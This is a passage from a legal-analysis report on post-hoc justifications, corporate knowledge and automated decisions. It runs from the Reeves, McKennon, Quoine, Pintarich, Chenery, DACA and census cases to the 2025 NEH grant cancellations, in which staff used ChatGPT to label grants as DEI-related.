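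Reeves testified that on the day he lost his job, the director of manufacturing blamed him for failing to report one worker's absence on two days in September. Reeves had been in hospital on both days. At trial the company relied on a broader set of timekeeping errors and on his failure to discipline latecomers, and its president testified that he had falsified pay records on purpose. Reeves attributed most of the errors to the automatic time clock, which often failed. When it did, supervisors checked who was at work and wrote in the starting time by hand. The company admitted that it had never calculated how much his supposed errors cost.

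The jury believed Reeves. An appeals court overturned the verdict, holding that even if the company's explanation was false, Reeves needed more evidence that age was the real reason. The Supreme Court reversed. Reeves had shown the basic facts that suggest discrimination: he was over forty, was qualified, lost his job and was replaced by younger people. Once an employee has shown such facts, a jury that disbelieves the employer's explanation may infer that the employer is covering up discrimination. The jury doesn't have to infer this, and it can't reasonably do so if the evidence clearly reveals another, lawful reason.

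An employer's change of story can become evidence of pretext if its two accounts conflict. The rule in *Reeves* is about false explanations, and at least one of two conflicting accounts must be false. The employer is also the party best placed to know the truth. Adding detail to an explanation, however, does not necessarily mean the employer lied.

The inference relies on an assumption about the employer, "who we generally assume acts with some reason", as Justice O'Connor's opinion puts it, quoting an earlier case. That assumption fits deployers badly. A manager who gives a false account of why a screening model rejected someone may be hiding a discriminatory reason, or may just be guessing. A jury that hears only the false account could easily infer a discriminatory reason. The employer's best protection would be a record, made at the time, of what determined the score.

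### Reading the rules afterwards

A company can also look for a reason, after the fact, to think its conduct was legal. Pharmacies run by SuperValu and Safeway supplied prescription drugs to patients on Medicare and Medicaid, government health programmes that often pay no more than a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. According to LexPlug's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc*, both companies introduced discounts to compete with Walmart, which began selling cheap generic drugs in 2006. Whistleblowers alleged that the discounted prices had become the usual ones, and that the companies knowingly billed the government more.

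The False Claims Act punishes those who "knowingly" submit false claims. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the companies could not have acted knowingly if their conduct fitted a reasonable reading of "usual and customary", even if they believed at the time that their claims were false. Defence lawyers had commonly used this kind of argument, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Post Hoc “Objective Reasonableness” Standard*, published by TAF, a group that supports whistleblowers.

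All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this argument in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). They held that a company's liability depends on what it knew and believed, and that a vague rule doesn't by itself show that the company thought it was complying. Deliberate ignorance and recklessness also count as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by making sure that nobody asks. The Court sent the case back, and it went to trial in Illinois in 2025. The jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims, but that the government had lost no money because of them.

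### The missing licence

Suppose a hospital uses an AI screener to sort applications for a radiographer job. The hospital wants younger staff, so it has set the screener to mark down anyone with more than 25 years' experience. The screener, which has no field for licences, rejects a 58-year-old, who sues. Six months after the rejection, the hospital's lawyers discover that his licence had lapsed before he applied.

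Under *McKennon*, the applicant can still win despite his lapsed licence, but the lapse can keep a court from ordering the hospital to hire him and can limit his back pay to about six months. To limit the remedies this way, the hospital would have to prove that it would have rejected him for the lapse alone if it had known at the time. It would probably fail if it had given two other recruits a month to renew their licences.

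The hospital might argue that someone without a licence was never qualified, and so can't establish even the basic facts of a discrimination claim. Fick reports that some courts accepted this argument before *McKennon*, and it is more persuasive for a missing licence than for copied documents. But the EEOC's guidance suggests otherwise. In one of its examples, an employer discovers that an employee lied on her résumé and lacks the minimum education for the job, but she can still recover damages for discrimination.

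The missing licence also can't become the reason for the rejection. If the hospital writes to tell the applicant that it rejected him because he had no licence, the explanation is false, and he can use that against the hospital, as Reeves did.

If the screener had checked licences as well as experience, the case would be more like Doyle's. The hospital could rerun the application without the experience penalty to see whether the screener still rejected it. That would be better evidence than executives' testimony about what they would have done. But the screener never checked licences, so rerunning it can't show that the licence would have mattered.

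The case also changes if the hospital had no unlawful motive and the screener rejected the applicant because it couldn't read his file's format. He could still bring a disparate impact claim like Derek Mobley's if the screener rejected older applicants more often, but he would have no claim of intentional discrimination for the hospital to answer with the licence. American employers can usually turn people down for poor reasons or none. Government agencies face a stricter rule and often can't defend a decision in court with a new reason.

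### Does this punish the employer for being right?

The hospital may feel it is unfair to have to pay an unlicensed radiographer for turning him down, since it should not have hired him anyway. Wayland made a similar complaint in the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing that back pay rewards employees for hiding their misconduct, and that those who hide it best are paid the longest.

The reply is that the hospital is liable for how it chose, and it was only luck that the applicant it rejected had a licence problem. The same setting would have rejected a 58-year-old whose licence was in order. If a late reason were a complete defence, an employer could discriminate freely and then hope to find something wrong with whoever sued. Fick warned that lawsuits would shift from the employer's motives to the employee's whole life and work history, which could deter people with good claims from suing.

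The rule in *McKennon* doesn't remove that incentive, because an employer that finds grounds for firing can still stop back pay from growing. The Court acknowledged the worry but expected awards of legal fees and penalties for abusive litigation to prevent most of the abuse. The EEOC went further for employers that search someone's past to retaliate for a complaint. It would let back pay run until the complaint is resolved, whatever the search turns up.

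The complaint still has some force against the six months' pay, because the applicant may not have been allowed to do the job during those months. The Court called the date of discovery only a starting point and let judges adjust the award in extraordinary circumstances. A judge could reasonably award this applicant less and still hold that the hospital broke the law.

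## Whose state of mind counts when software acts: Quoine and Pintarich

In Christine McKennon's case, the court could examine what executives knew. When software carries out a transaction overnight, the transaction may be over before anyone knows about it. Courts in Singapore and Australia have had to apply rules about what someone knew or concluded to events that nobody was thinking about at the time.

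### Thirteen trades in the night

The dispute in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) arose from an incomplete password change. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making there, which means it constantly placed orders to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program set the prices for these orders using data from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade Ethereum (ETH) for Bitcoin (BTC). Over the next six days the exchange's list of open orders shrank.

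B2C2, a trading firm, also used software to place orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had designed it almost alone. It normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange, and it would have stopped working without enough orders. Boonen had therefore given it a fallback price, which he called a "deep price", of 10 BTC for each ETH it sold. The market rate was about 0.04 BTC.

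Quoine's exchange also lent to traders, and its software automatically closed a trader's position when it calculated that the trader might not be able to repay. With so few orders left, the software miscalculated this risk for two traders who had borrowed ETH. On 19 April the exchange started buying ETH for them at the best price available, moving to higher-priced orders until it reached B2C2's. In thirteen trades B2C2 sold about 309 ETH for about 3,092 BTC, roughly 250 times the 12 BTC or so it would have received at the market rate.

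Boonen saw the trades the next morning and sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. In Singapore, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew or should have known, but nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening.

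### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges considered the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's program could do only what he had programmed it to do. Working backwards from the program's output, they asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the deep price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

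They concluded that he was not. He wanted the program to keep running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at the deep price, and had not considered in detail how such a trade might happen. He had also lowered the price twice, most recently from 50 BTC to 10.

Boonen's knowledge counted from the writing of the program until the trades. If he had learned of the breakdown on 18 April and left the program running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted. His email did not count because it showed only what he thought after the trades. The knowledge in *McKennon* also came too late to affect what had already happened.

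The majority had another ground for rejecting the defence besides its account of whose knowledge counts. The two traders were wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, but not about any term of their contracts, and that was arguably enough to defeat the stricter version of the plea.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, thought the majority had left out the state of the market at the time of the trade, which is what usually reveals a mistake. Under the majority's test, Quoine would have to show either that Boonen had foreseen this particular breakdown or that every conceivable trade at the deep price would be a mistake. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the circumstances. The answer was in Boonen's email. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he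 did not think people who use them accept the risk of being bound by an obvious malfunction. He pointed out that the same problem could arise without anyone being at fault, for example if a mouse had eaten a cable.

Mance would have made the contracts voidable, so that a court could still refuse to undo them if an innocent third party had bought the coins. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the Bitcoin on other exchanges.

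The majority found it "wholly artificial" to imagine the traders inspecting a deal when they had chosen to trade in a way that gave them no chance to do so. They have a point, because Mance's test relies on a state of mind that nobody had when the trades took place. It resembles the manager's claim that the lender would have refused the loan anyway. But the evidence for Mance's hypothetical was unusually good, because Boonen recognized the error within hours, against his own firm's interest.

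### If nobody chose the rule

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, which it defined as always producing the same output from the same input. The court also mentioned that the program could not develop its own responses, and this mattered more. Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 BTC, so a court could ask him why he chose it. Determinism can't be what makes the programmer's state of mind relevant, because a lender's scoring model is usually deterministic too.

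With a trained model, there may be no person whose reasons a court could examine. Its developers choose the training data and what the model should predict, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit. If the model rejects a loan applicant because of the age of their oldest account, no programmer decided that it should. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

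Some of the ruling would still apply. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whose commentary the court discussed, had objected that a programmer can't know about future mistakes. The majority replied that knowing about the *type* of mistake is enough. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that a hiring model marks down people with gaps in their work history need not have foreseen any particular applicant. The majority also counted the knowledge of whoever is running the program, and treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. A deployer that sees a pattern in its model's errors and keeps the model running to profit from it could fall under the ruling even though nobody wrote the pattern into the code.

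Under the majority's approach, however, if nobody anticipated that kind of output, there is no guilty knowledge and the deployer keeps the benefit. Mance's test is easier to apply to trained models because it doesn't depend on how the software acquired its rule. But it only helps when the error is obvious to anyone who looks, as with a price 250 times too high. A wrongly refused loan usually looks like any other refused loan.

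### A letter its sender had not read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office wanted the Federal Court of Australia to find that its official had not made up his mind.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax by the end of January while the office considered the interest. Celantano then keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano had not read the letter and couldn't explain afterwards how the sentence about interest had got in.

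Pintarich's bank lent him the money in reliance on the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later demanded the rest of the interest, about $345,000. Both sides accepted that if the office had already decided to cancel that interest, it could not decide the matter again, so the case depended on whether the letter was a decision or recorded one.

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would settle the whole debt. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest, because a decision requires someone to go through "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and then express that conclusion outwardly. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel more than $75,000. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative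 Law* (2018) explains that the majority took this test from an earlier judgment by Justice Finn. But that case concerned a refugee tribunal member who had plainly made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his decision became final.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions generally involve a mental process, but thought this was quickly becoming "an artefact of the past" because agencies were already using automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. People could ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, he reasoned, but Celantano had the authority to decide this request and the job of dealing with it. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. He added that a court order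 is still a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended.

The majority acknowledged that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this because officials increasingly depended on automation. He looks right about that, since software that drafts letters is now common in offices.

The tax office benefited from its official's lack of thought, whereas Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt. This is partly because they faced different claims. Moffatt sued over a misleading statement, while Pintarich argued that an official had used a statutory power. The judges in Pintarich's case themselves raised the possibility of a claim in contract or estoppel (a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on), but they refused to let him add these claims on appeal because the tax office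 might have called different evidence at the trial. So the case doesn't establish that an agency can always disown its letters.

Kerr's approach would have made the letter to Pintarich a binding decision, but there would still have been no reason behind it, because nobody at the tax office had considered whether he deserved to have the interest cancelled.

### Australian law since then

If a decision always needed a mental process, a fully automated refusal would not be a decision. The majority did not hold that every decision needs a mental process, and they accepted that their test might not suit every issue. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the agency's own decision. Kerr gave the law on registering business names as an example.

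The Australian government has been slow to introduce a general law on automated government decisions. Its automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, Robodebt, wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). In 2023 a royal commission found the scheme unlawful and called for consistent legislation on automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ended in January 2025, and the department was still considering a framework that August. In July 2026, Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* reported that the government had again made developing a framework a priority.

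In September 2026 Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) lists the bill's main elements as mandatory transparency, human oversight and rights of review. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, which might well include a decision to cancel interest. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards.

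A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that organizations may have to state in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. This can apply even if a person makes the final decision. A rejected applicant could learn from the policy that software was involved, but not why it produced that result.

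### How a company knows anything

The question of whose mind counts is much older than software, because a company can know things only through somebody or something else. In *Quoine* the answer was easy in one respect because the programmer was also a director of the firm.

American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a credit manager reads a report showing that a model marks down certain neighbourhoods, they would treat the lender as knowing it too. But many deployers buy their software from vendors, whose programmers are not their employees. Read literally, the majority's rule in *Quoine* would count the programmer's knowledge as the deployer's. In *Mobley*, Workday's lawyer took the opposite view about employers whose vendor had secretly built a discriminatory tool.

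Many Commonwealth courts start from *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission*, which the Privy Council decided in 1995 on appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers had used Meridian's money to buy a large stake in a listed company without telling the board. The law required an investor to disclose such a stake once it knew that it had one. Lord Hoffmann held that a court must ask whose knowledge the particular rule was meant to count as the company's, rather than apply a single test to every rule. A duty to disclose would achieve little if companies could avoid it by keeping their directors uninformed, so it was enough that the manager who bought the shares knew.

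*Meridian* is a sensible way of choosing between people who know different things, but it can't help if the right person knew nothing. Celantano was obviously the right person for the request to cancel Pintarich's interest, and he hadn't reached a conclusion.

A US appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

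This collective knowledge doctrine is disputed. Critics argue that evidence of the bank's indifference to its duties could have supported the conviction without combining what different employees knew. In 2010 another appeals court, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, refused to let a jury combine employees' innocent knowledge under the False Claims Act, the statute at issue in *SuperValu*.

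Suppose a lender's data scientist knows that its model uses postcodes, and a colleague in another department knows which postcodes are mostly Black. Combining what they know might justify holding the lender liable for not noticing the risk, but it doesn't show that the lender refused anyone because of race. The two employees may never have spoken, whereas the members of List and Pettit's loan committee, who had no shared reason for refusing, had at least combined their views by voting.

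### Counting the software as part of the mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis warns that companies will become harder to hold liable as they move decisions from employees to algorithms, because the law defines corporate misconduct by what employees do and think. Diamantis proposes that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

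The idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the brain. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Otto relies on his notebook as other people rely on memory, so Clark and Chalmers say he believed the museum was at that address before he looked.

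This could have changed *Quoine*. B2C2's software recorded how few orders were left, and the firm was connected to fifteen exchanges, so its systems probably also held the ordinary market price. If B2C2 knew everything on its systems, it arguably knew during the night that something had gone badly wrong.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to the extended mind thesis because connecting a tool to a thinking process doesn't make the tool part of that process. A scoring model is also a worse candidate for being part of a mind than Otto's notebook. Otto can read the address in his notebook, doubt it, correct it and use it to plan a bus journey. Nobody at the lender could do that with the internal numbers that produced a refusal, so it is odd to say the lender had them in mind.

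Diamantis could reply that the proposal is meant to stop companies from escaping liability, and that the law already attributes mental states to companies without finding a matching thought in anyone's head. That is a fair defence of the proposal as a rule about liability. But the rejected applicant asked what the lender had against them, and a lender that can't interpret its model still couldn't answer, even if the law declared the model part of the lender's mind.

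## Why government agencies may not defend decisions with new reasons

US government agencies have less freedom than private employers to act for poor reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", so it needs to know the agency's reasons. It normally considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If an official later thinks of a better reason, the agency can't use it to defend the old decision, though it may be able to decide again.

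### The managers' shares

The rule comes from a dispute over a company that owned water, gas and electricity suppliers in thirteen states. Under a 1935 statute, the company could reorganize only if the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, found the plan fair to investors. Between 1937 and 1940, while the Commission was considering a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. One of them, C. T. Chenery, bought more than two thirds of these shares. The final plan would convert the managers' preferred shares into shares of a new company, and those new shares would have a total book value of about $1.16 million.

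The managers had bought openly and at the market price, and the Commission accepted that they had been honest. But it compared them to trustees and concluded that existing court decisions barred people in that position from such trading. It would approve the plan only if the managers gave up these shares for what they had paid, plus 4% interest. The other 6,000 or so preferred shareholders could convert their shares.

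In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, found that the earlier court decisions did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers made the better argument that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that the Commission knew from experience how they could abuse that control. Frankfurter agreed that the Commission could have relied on such considerations. But it had not, and the Court would judge it by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

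If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeal court will uphold it, because sending the case back would waste time. But Frankfurter compared the Commission to a jury rather than a trial judge. Just as an appeal court can't make a finding of fact that only a jury could make, it can't make a policy judgment that Congress left to an agency.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Commission's reasons were already clear. The Court could make the Commission "use more words", he wrote, but it was hard to see what they would add.

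When the managers asked again to convert their shares, the Commission refused, this time relying on its own experience. It reasoned that managers who can influence dividends, accounts and the progress of a reorganization will be tempted to keep the share price low while they are buying. Because it would be practically impossible to prove that nobody had suffered, the Commission would deny them the profit even if they had acted in good faith.

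In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order. Justice Frank Murphy, one of the 1943 dissenters, wrote that the Court had rejected only the Commission's reasons, so the Commission had been free to reach the same result for better ones. Justice Robert Jackson protested that the order, the evidence and the statute were the same as before, and he thought judicial review on these terms was "a hopeless formality". He also mocked the Court for deferring to the Commission's accumulated experience of a problem the Commission had never faced before.

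Jackson's suspicion is hard to dismiss, since an agency that has spent years defending an order will want to keep it. But the second refusal differed from the lawyers' argument because the commissioners had the power to let the managers convert their shares, considered doing so, and refused for reasons they put in writing. If the commissioners were sincere, those were their actual reasons for the second refusal, though they never became the reasons for the original order.

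### Ending DACA

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). It let people who had come to the United States as children and had no legal status apply for two years of protection from deportation and for permission to work. About 700,000 people used it.

In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the Department of Homeland Security that DACA was unlawful. The next day Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, announced that she was ending it for that reason alone. DACA recipients, states and others sued. A judge in Washington found Duke's explanation inadequate and gave the department ninety days to explain the legal problem more fully.

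By then Kirstjen Nielsen had replaced Duke. In a June 2018 memorandum, Nielsen let Duke's decision stand and gave three reasons for thinking it sound. First, she agreed that DACA was unlawful. Second, she had serious doubts about its legality and wanted to avoid legally questionable policies, even if DACA might turn out to be lawful. Third, she had policy reasons, such as a belief that Congress should decide whether to grant relief to a whole class of immigrants.

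In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, Chief Justice Roberts (2020) wrote for a majority of five that the department had two options. It could explain its reasoning from September 2017 more fully, without adding new reasons. Or it could make a new decision, for any reasons it liked, as long as it followed the procedures that a new decision requires.

Because Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, she could only expand on Duke's single reason. Roberts disregarded her policy reasons as post-hoc rationalization. Her doubts about legality sound close to Duke's reason, but Roberts disregarded them too, because an agency may choose to keep a policy it has doubts about and presumably has to act only if it has found the policy illegal.

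Duke's memorandum did not justify ending DACA on its own. The legal objection concerned the benefits that came with DACA, such as work permits, but Duke gave no reason for also ending the protection from deportation. She also did not consider how far people had come to rely on the programme. Nielsen considered this nine months later, which was too late to defend Duke's decision.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *DACA Decision* (2020), thought the majority had misunderstood the rule. He thought the rule stops an agency's lawyers from inventing reasons in court, but Nielsen headed the department and had the authority to keep DACA or end it. He found it odd to exclude an official explanation because it came late and then send the case back so the same department could explain itself. Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

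Kavanaugh is right that Nielsen could have met the majority's objection with a small change to her text, by writing that she had considered whether to keep DACA and was now ending it. But she would then have been responsible for choosing to end it. Duke had presented the end of DACA as legally required, and by defending Duke's decision, Nielsen could offer policy reasons without making a new decision that rested on them.

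### Deciding again and describing again

Suppose a federal benefits office that uses software to sort disability claims rejects a woman's claim for lack of medical evidence. After she sues, an official opens the file and notices that it also lacks proof of her work history.

If the official tells the court that the office rejected the claimant because of her missing work history, this redescribes the old decision, and the court should ignore it. If the office has the power to reopen the claim, it can tell her about the gap, consider her answer and decide again. She may already have the proof. If the office still refuses, she can challenge the new refusal, which has its own date and reasons.

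Kavanaugh's dissent would not help the office much. He accepted that courts may need to be stricter about late explanations when an agency has decided an individual's case, because that person has a right to a fair process. Courts have applied a similar rule to administrators of private benefit plans. The agency rule also came up again in litigation over humanities grants that officials cancelled using reasons generated by ChatGPT.

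### A reason made to order

An agency can obey the timing rule and still give a false reason. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said at the time that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The lawsuit that followed uncovered more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. The Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) recounts that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, and that nothing suggested he was thinking about voting rights at the time. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get a request for it from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in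 the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. Eventually Ross spoke to the Attorney General, and the Justice Department sent a request that drew heavily on material from Ross's staff. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support asking the question. But the Court sent the decision back because the only reason Ross had given seemed to have been "contrived". In this report's terms, Ross had stated a justifying reason on time, but it was not his operative reason.

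Courts rarely look this far into an agency's motives. They normally consider only the agency's explanation and the record it had when it decided. For a court to look beyond these, a challenger needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Courts don't reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones, and Roberts accepted that politics routinely influences policy. He thought the trial judge had acted too early in ordering officials to produce evidence from outside the record, though the internal documents later justified most of it. Ross himself did not have to testify. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in part, complained that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

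The high threshold matters for automated decisions. If the benefits office's letters always cite "insufficient medical evidence", regardless of what produced the software's score, the office is giving its reason at the time of the decision, but that reason may be false in many cases. To show this, the woman who sued would need evidence like the Commerce Department's internal documents, perhaps a record of the inputs that drove her score. Without such evidence, a court would probably accept the reason in the letter.

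### The English version

English courts start from a similar position but allow more exceptions. In *R v. Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a man who had moved from Greece to London with his family asked the council for housing. He said relatives had harassed them there. The council refused, writing that it was not satisfied the harassment had happened and that he had made himself homeless by leaving Greece. After he went to court, the official responsible gave a different reason in sworn evidence, which was that the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if his story was true.

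The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this. Lord Justice Hutchison held that a court may admit late evidence to clarify an agency's reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them, for example where someone left out a word or expressed a point badly. The purpose of such evidence should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

The official in *Ermakov* said the new reason had been his real reason all along. A court that cared only about operative reasons would have tried to find out whether that was true. But the council had a legal duty to tell Ermakov why it had refused him, and he had used its letter to decide whether to sue and what to argue. If the letter gave the wrong reason, the council had failed in that duty, and it could not correct the failure by giving the right one after he had prepared his case.

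### Is the rule worth the delay?

The dispute in *Chenery* lasted from 1941 to 1947, and the managers still lost on the same terms. In the DACA case, Kavanaugh similarly predicted that the department would relabel Nielsen's memorandum and reissue it. If agencies can usually do that, the rule adds years of litigation and changes only how they document their decisions.

Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, defends the Court's refusal to consider Nielsen's later reasons, though he co-wrote a brief for the challengers. Roberts himself argued that people can respond properly only if they know which reasons they have to answer. Otherwise, courts would be chasing "a moving target", and the public could not tell an agency's real views from whatever its lawyers found convenient. Frankfurter gave another reason, which is that a judge who accepts a lawyer's new policy argument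 is enforcing a policy that no authorized official has adopted.

Later events also count against the idea that the rule changes nothing. The Trump administration did not complete a new rescission of DACA before it left office, and Dorf on Law's *United States v. Texas, Regents, and the Roberts Legacy on DACA* (2023) describes President Biden issuing an order immediately after taking over. The census ruling came on 27 June 2019, and SCOTUSblog reported that the government had been saying it needed to finalize the questionnaire by the end of that month. The 2020 census did not ask about citizenship.

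However, these outcomes depended a lot on timing, and they don't show that anyone at either department changed their mind. Justice Samuel Alito objected that the courts had blocked the end of DACA for a whole presidential term without holding that the government lacked the power to end it. Such delay is a serious drawback, and it affects lawful policies as well as unlawful ones. The majority would answer that Nielsen could have avoided most of the delay by making a new decision in June 2018.

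England has tried to reduce the waste with a statute that, since 2015, has required its courts to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the agency's error, unless there is an exceptional public interest. This resembles the same-decision defence that the Ohio school board used against Doyle. The English rule works well enough where the agency had little choice, as when a claimant plainly fails a fixed age limit. But where the agency had real discretion, the judge has to predict how officials would have used it, which is very close to deciding for them.

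The case for sending a decision back is strongest when the agency might change its mind. In 1947 the Court could point to a long opinion as evidence that the commissioners had studied the problem again. Such an opinion is weaker evidence now that a language model can write a long and careful one in seconds. The benefits office could use a model to draft new reasons for a thousand old refusals and put today's date on them. It would have decided a claim again only if someone with the power to grant that claim had considered doing so.

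## The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's reasons

The benefits office is imaginary, but in April 2025 US officials cancelled grants in bulk with the help of reasons that a language model had written. The officials had these reasons before they acted, so the usual objection to reasons given after the fact didn't apply, but it was harder to say whose reasons they were.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and teaching. Outside experts read each application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of private citizens advises the chair, who decides. The agency had almost never cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancellations, and those he described were for breaking the terms of the grant. Then, in three days, more than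 1,400 recipients got nearly identical letters cancelling grants worth over $100 million.

Three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies, sued. So did the Authors Guild and seven writers and academics. On 7 May, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for all of them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She did so without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

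### One question about every grant

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and a few related subjects.

On 12 March two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, came to meet the agency's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office the president had set up to cut spending, and neither had experience in government or awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

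For each grant that NEH staff had marked "N/A", Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he later testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications.

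Some of the answers are hard to follow. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarized the project, overran the character limit and added "#DEI". Another grant would have digitized decaying tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, and ChatGPT said that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. It also answered yes for the restoration of a house in Albany, New York, because the project would celebrate the culture of the Dutch colonial period.

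Fox pasted ChatGPT's answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff's ratings. The government cancelled 1,057 grants because of a supposed link to DEI. It cancelled most of the others because the Biden administration had awarded them. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived, many of them for editing the papers of people like George Washington and Albert Einstein.

### Different reasons in the letters

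Recipients learned nothing about DEI or ChatGPT from their letters. In a version dated 1 April, the government wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that it "materially fails to comply" with the grant agreement. It added that the NEH was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda", and cited a February order for the agency to drop any activity the law didn't require.

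DOGE never checked whether any recipient had broken the grant terms, so the statement about non-compliance had no basis. ChatGPT had flagged a whaling museum's grant because the museum wanted its new exhibit to be "inclusive". The museum could have proved that it had followed every term without changing the outcome. The phrase about the president's agenda was closer to the truth, since ending DEI was part of that agenda, but it gave recipients nothing specific to dispute.

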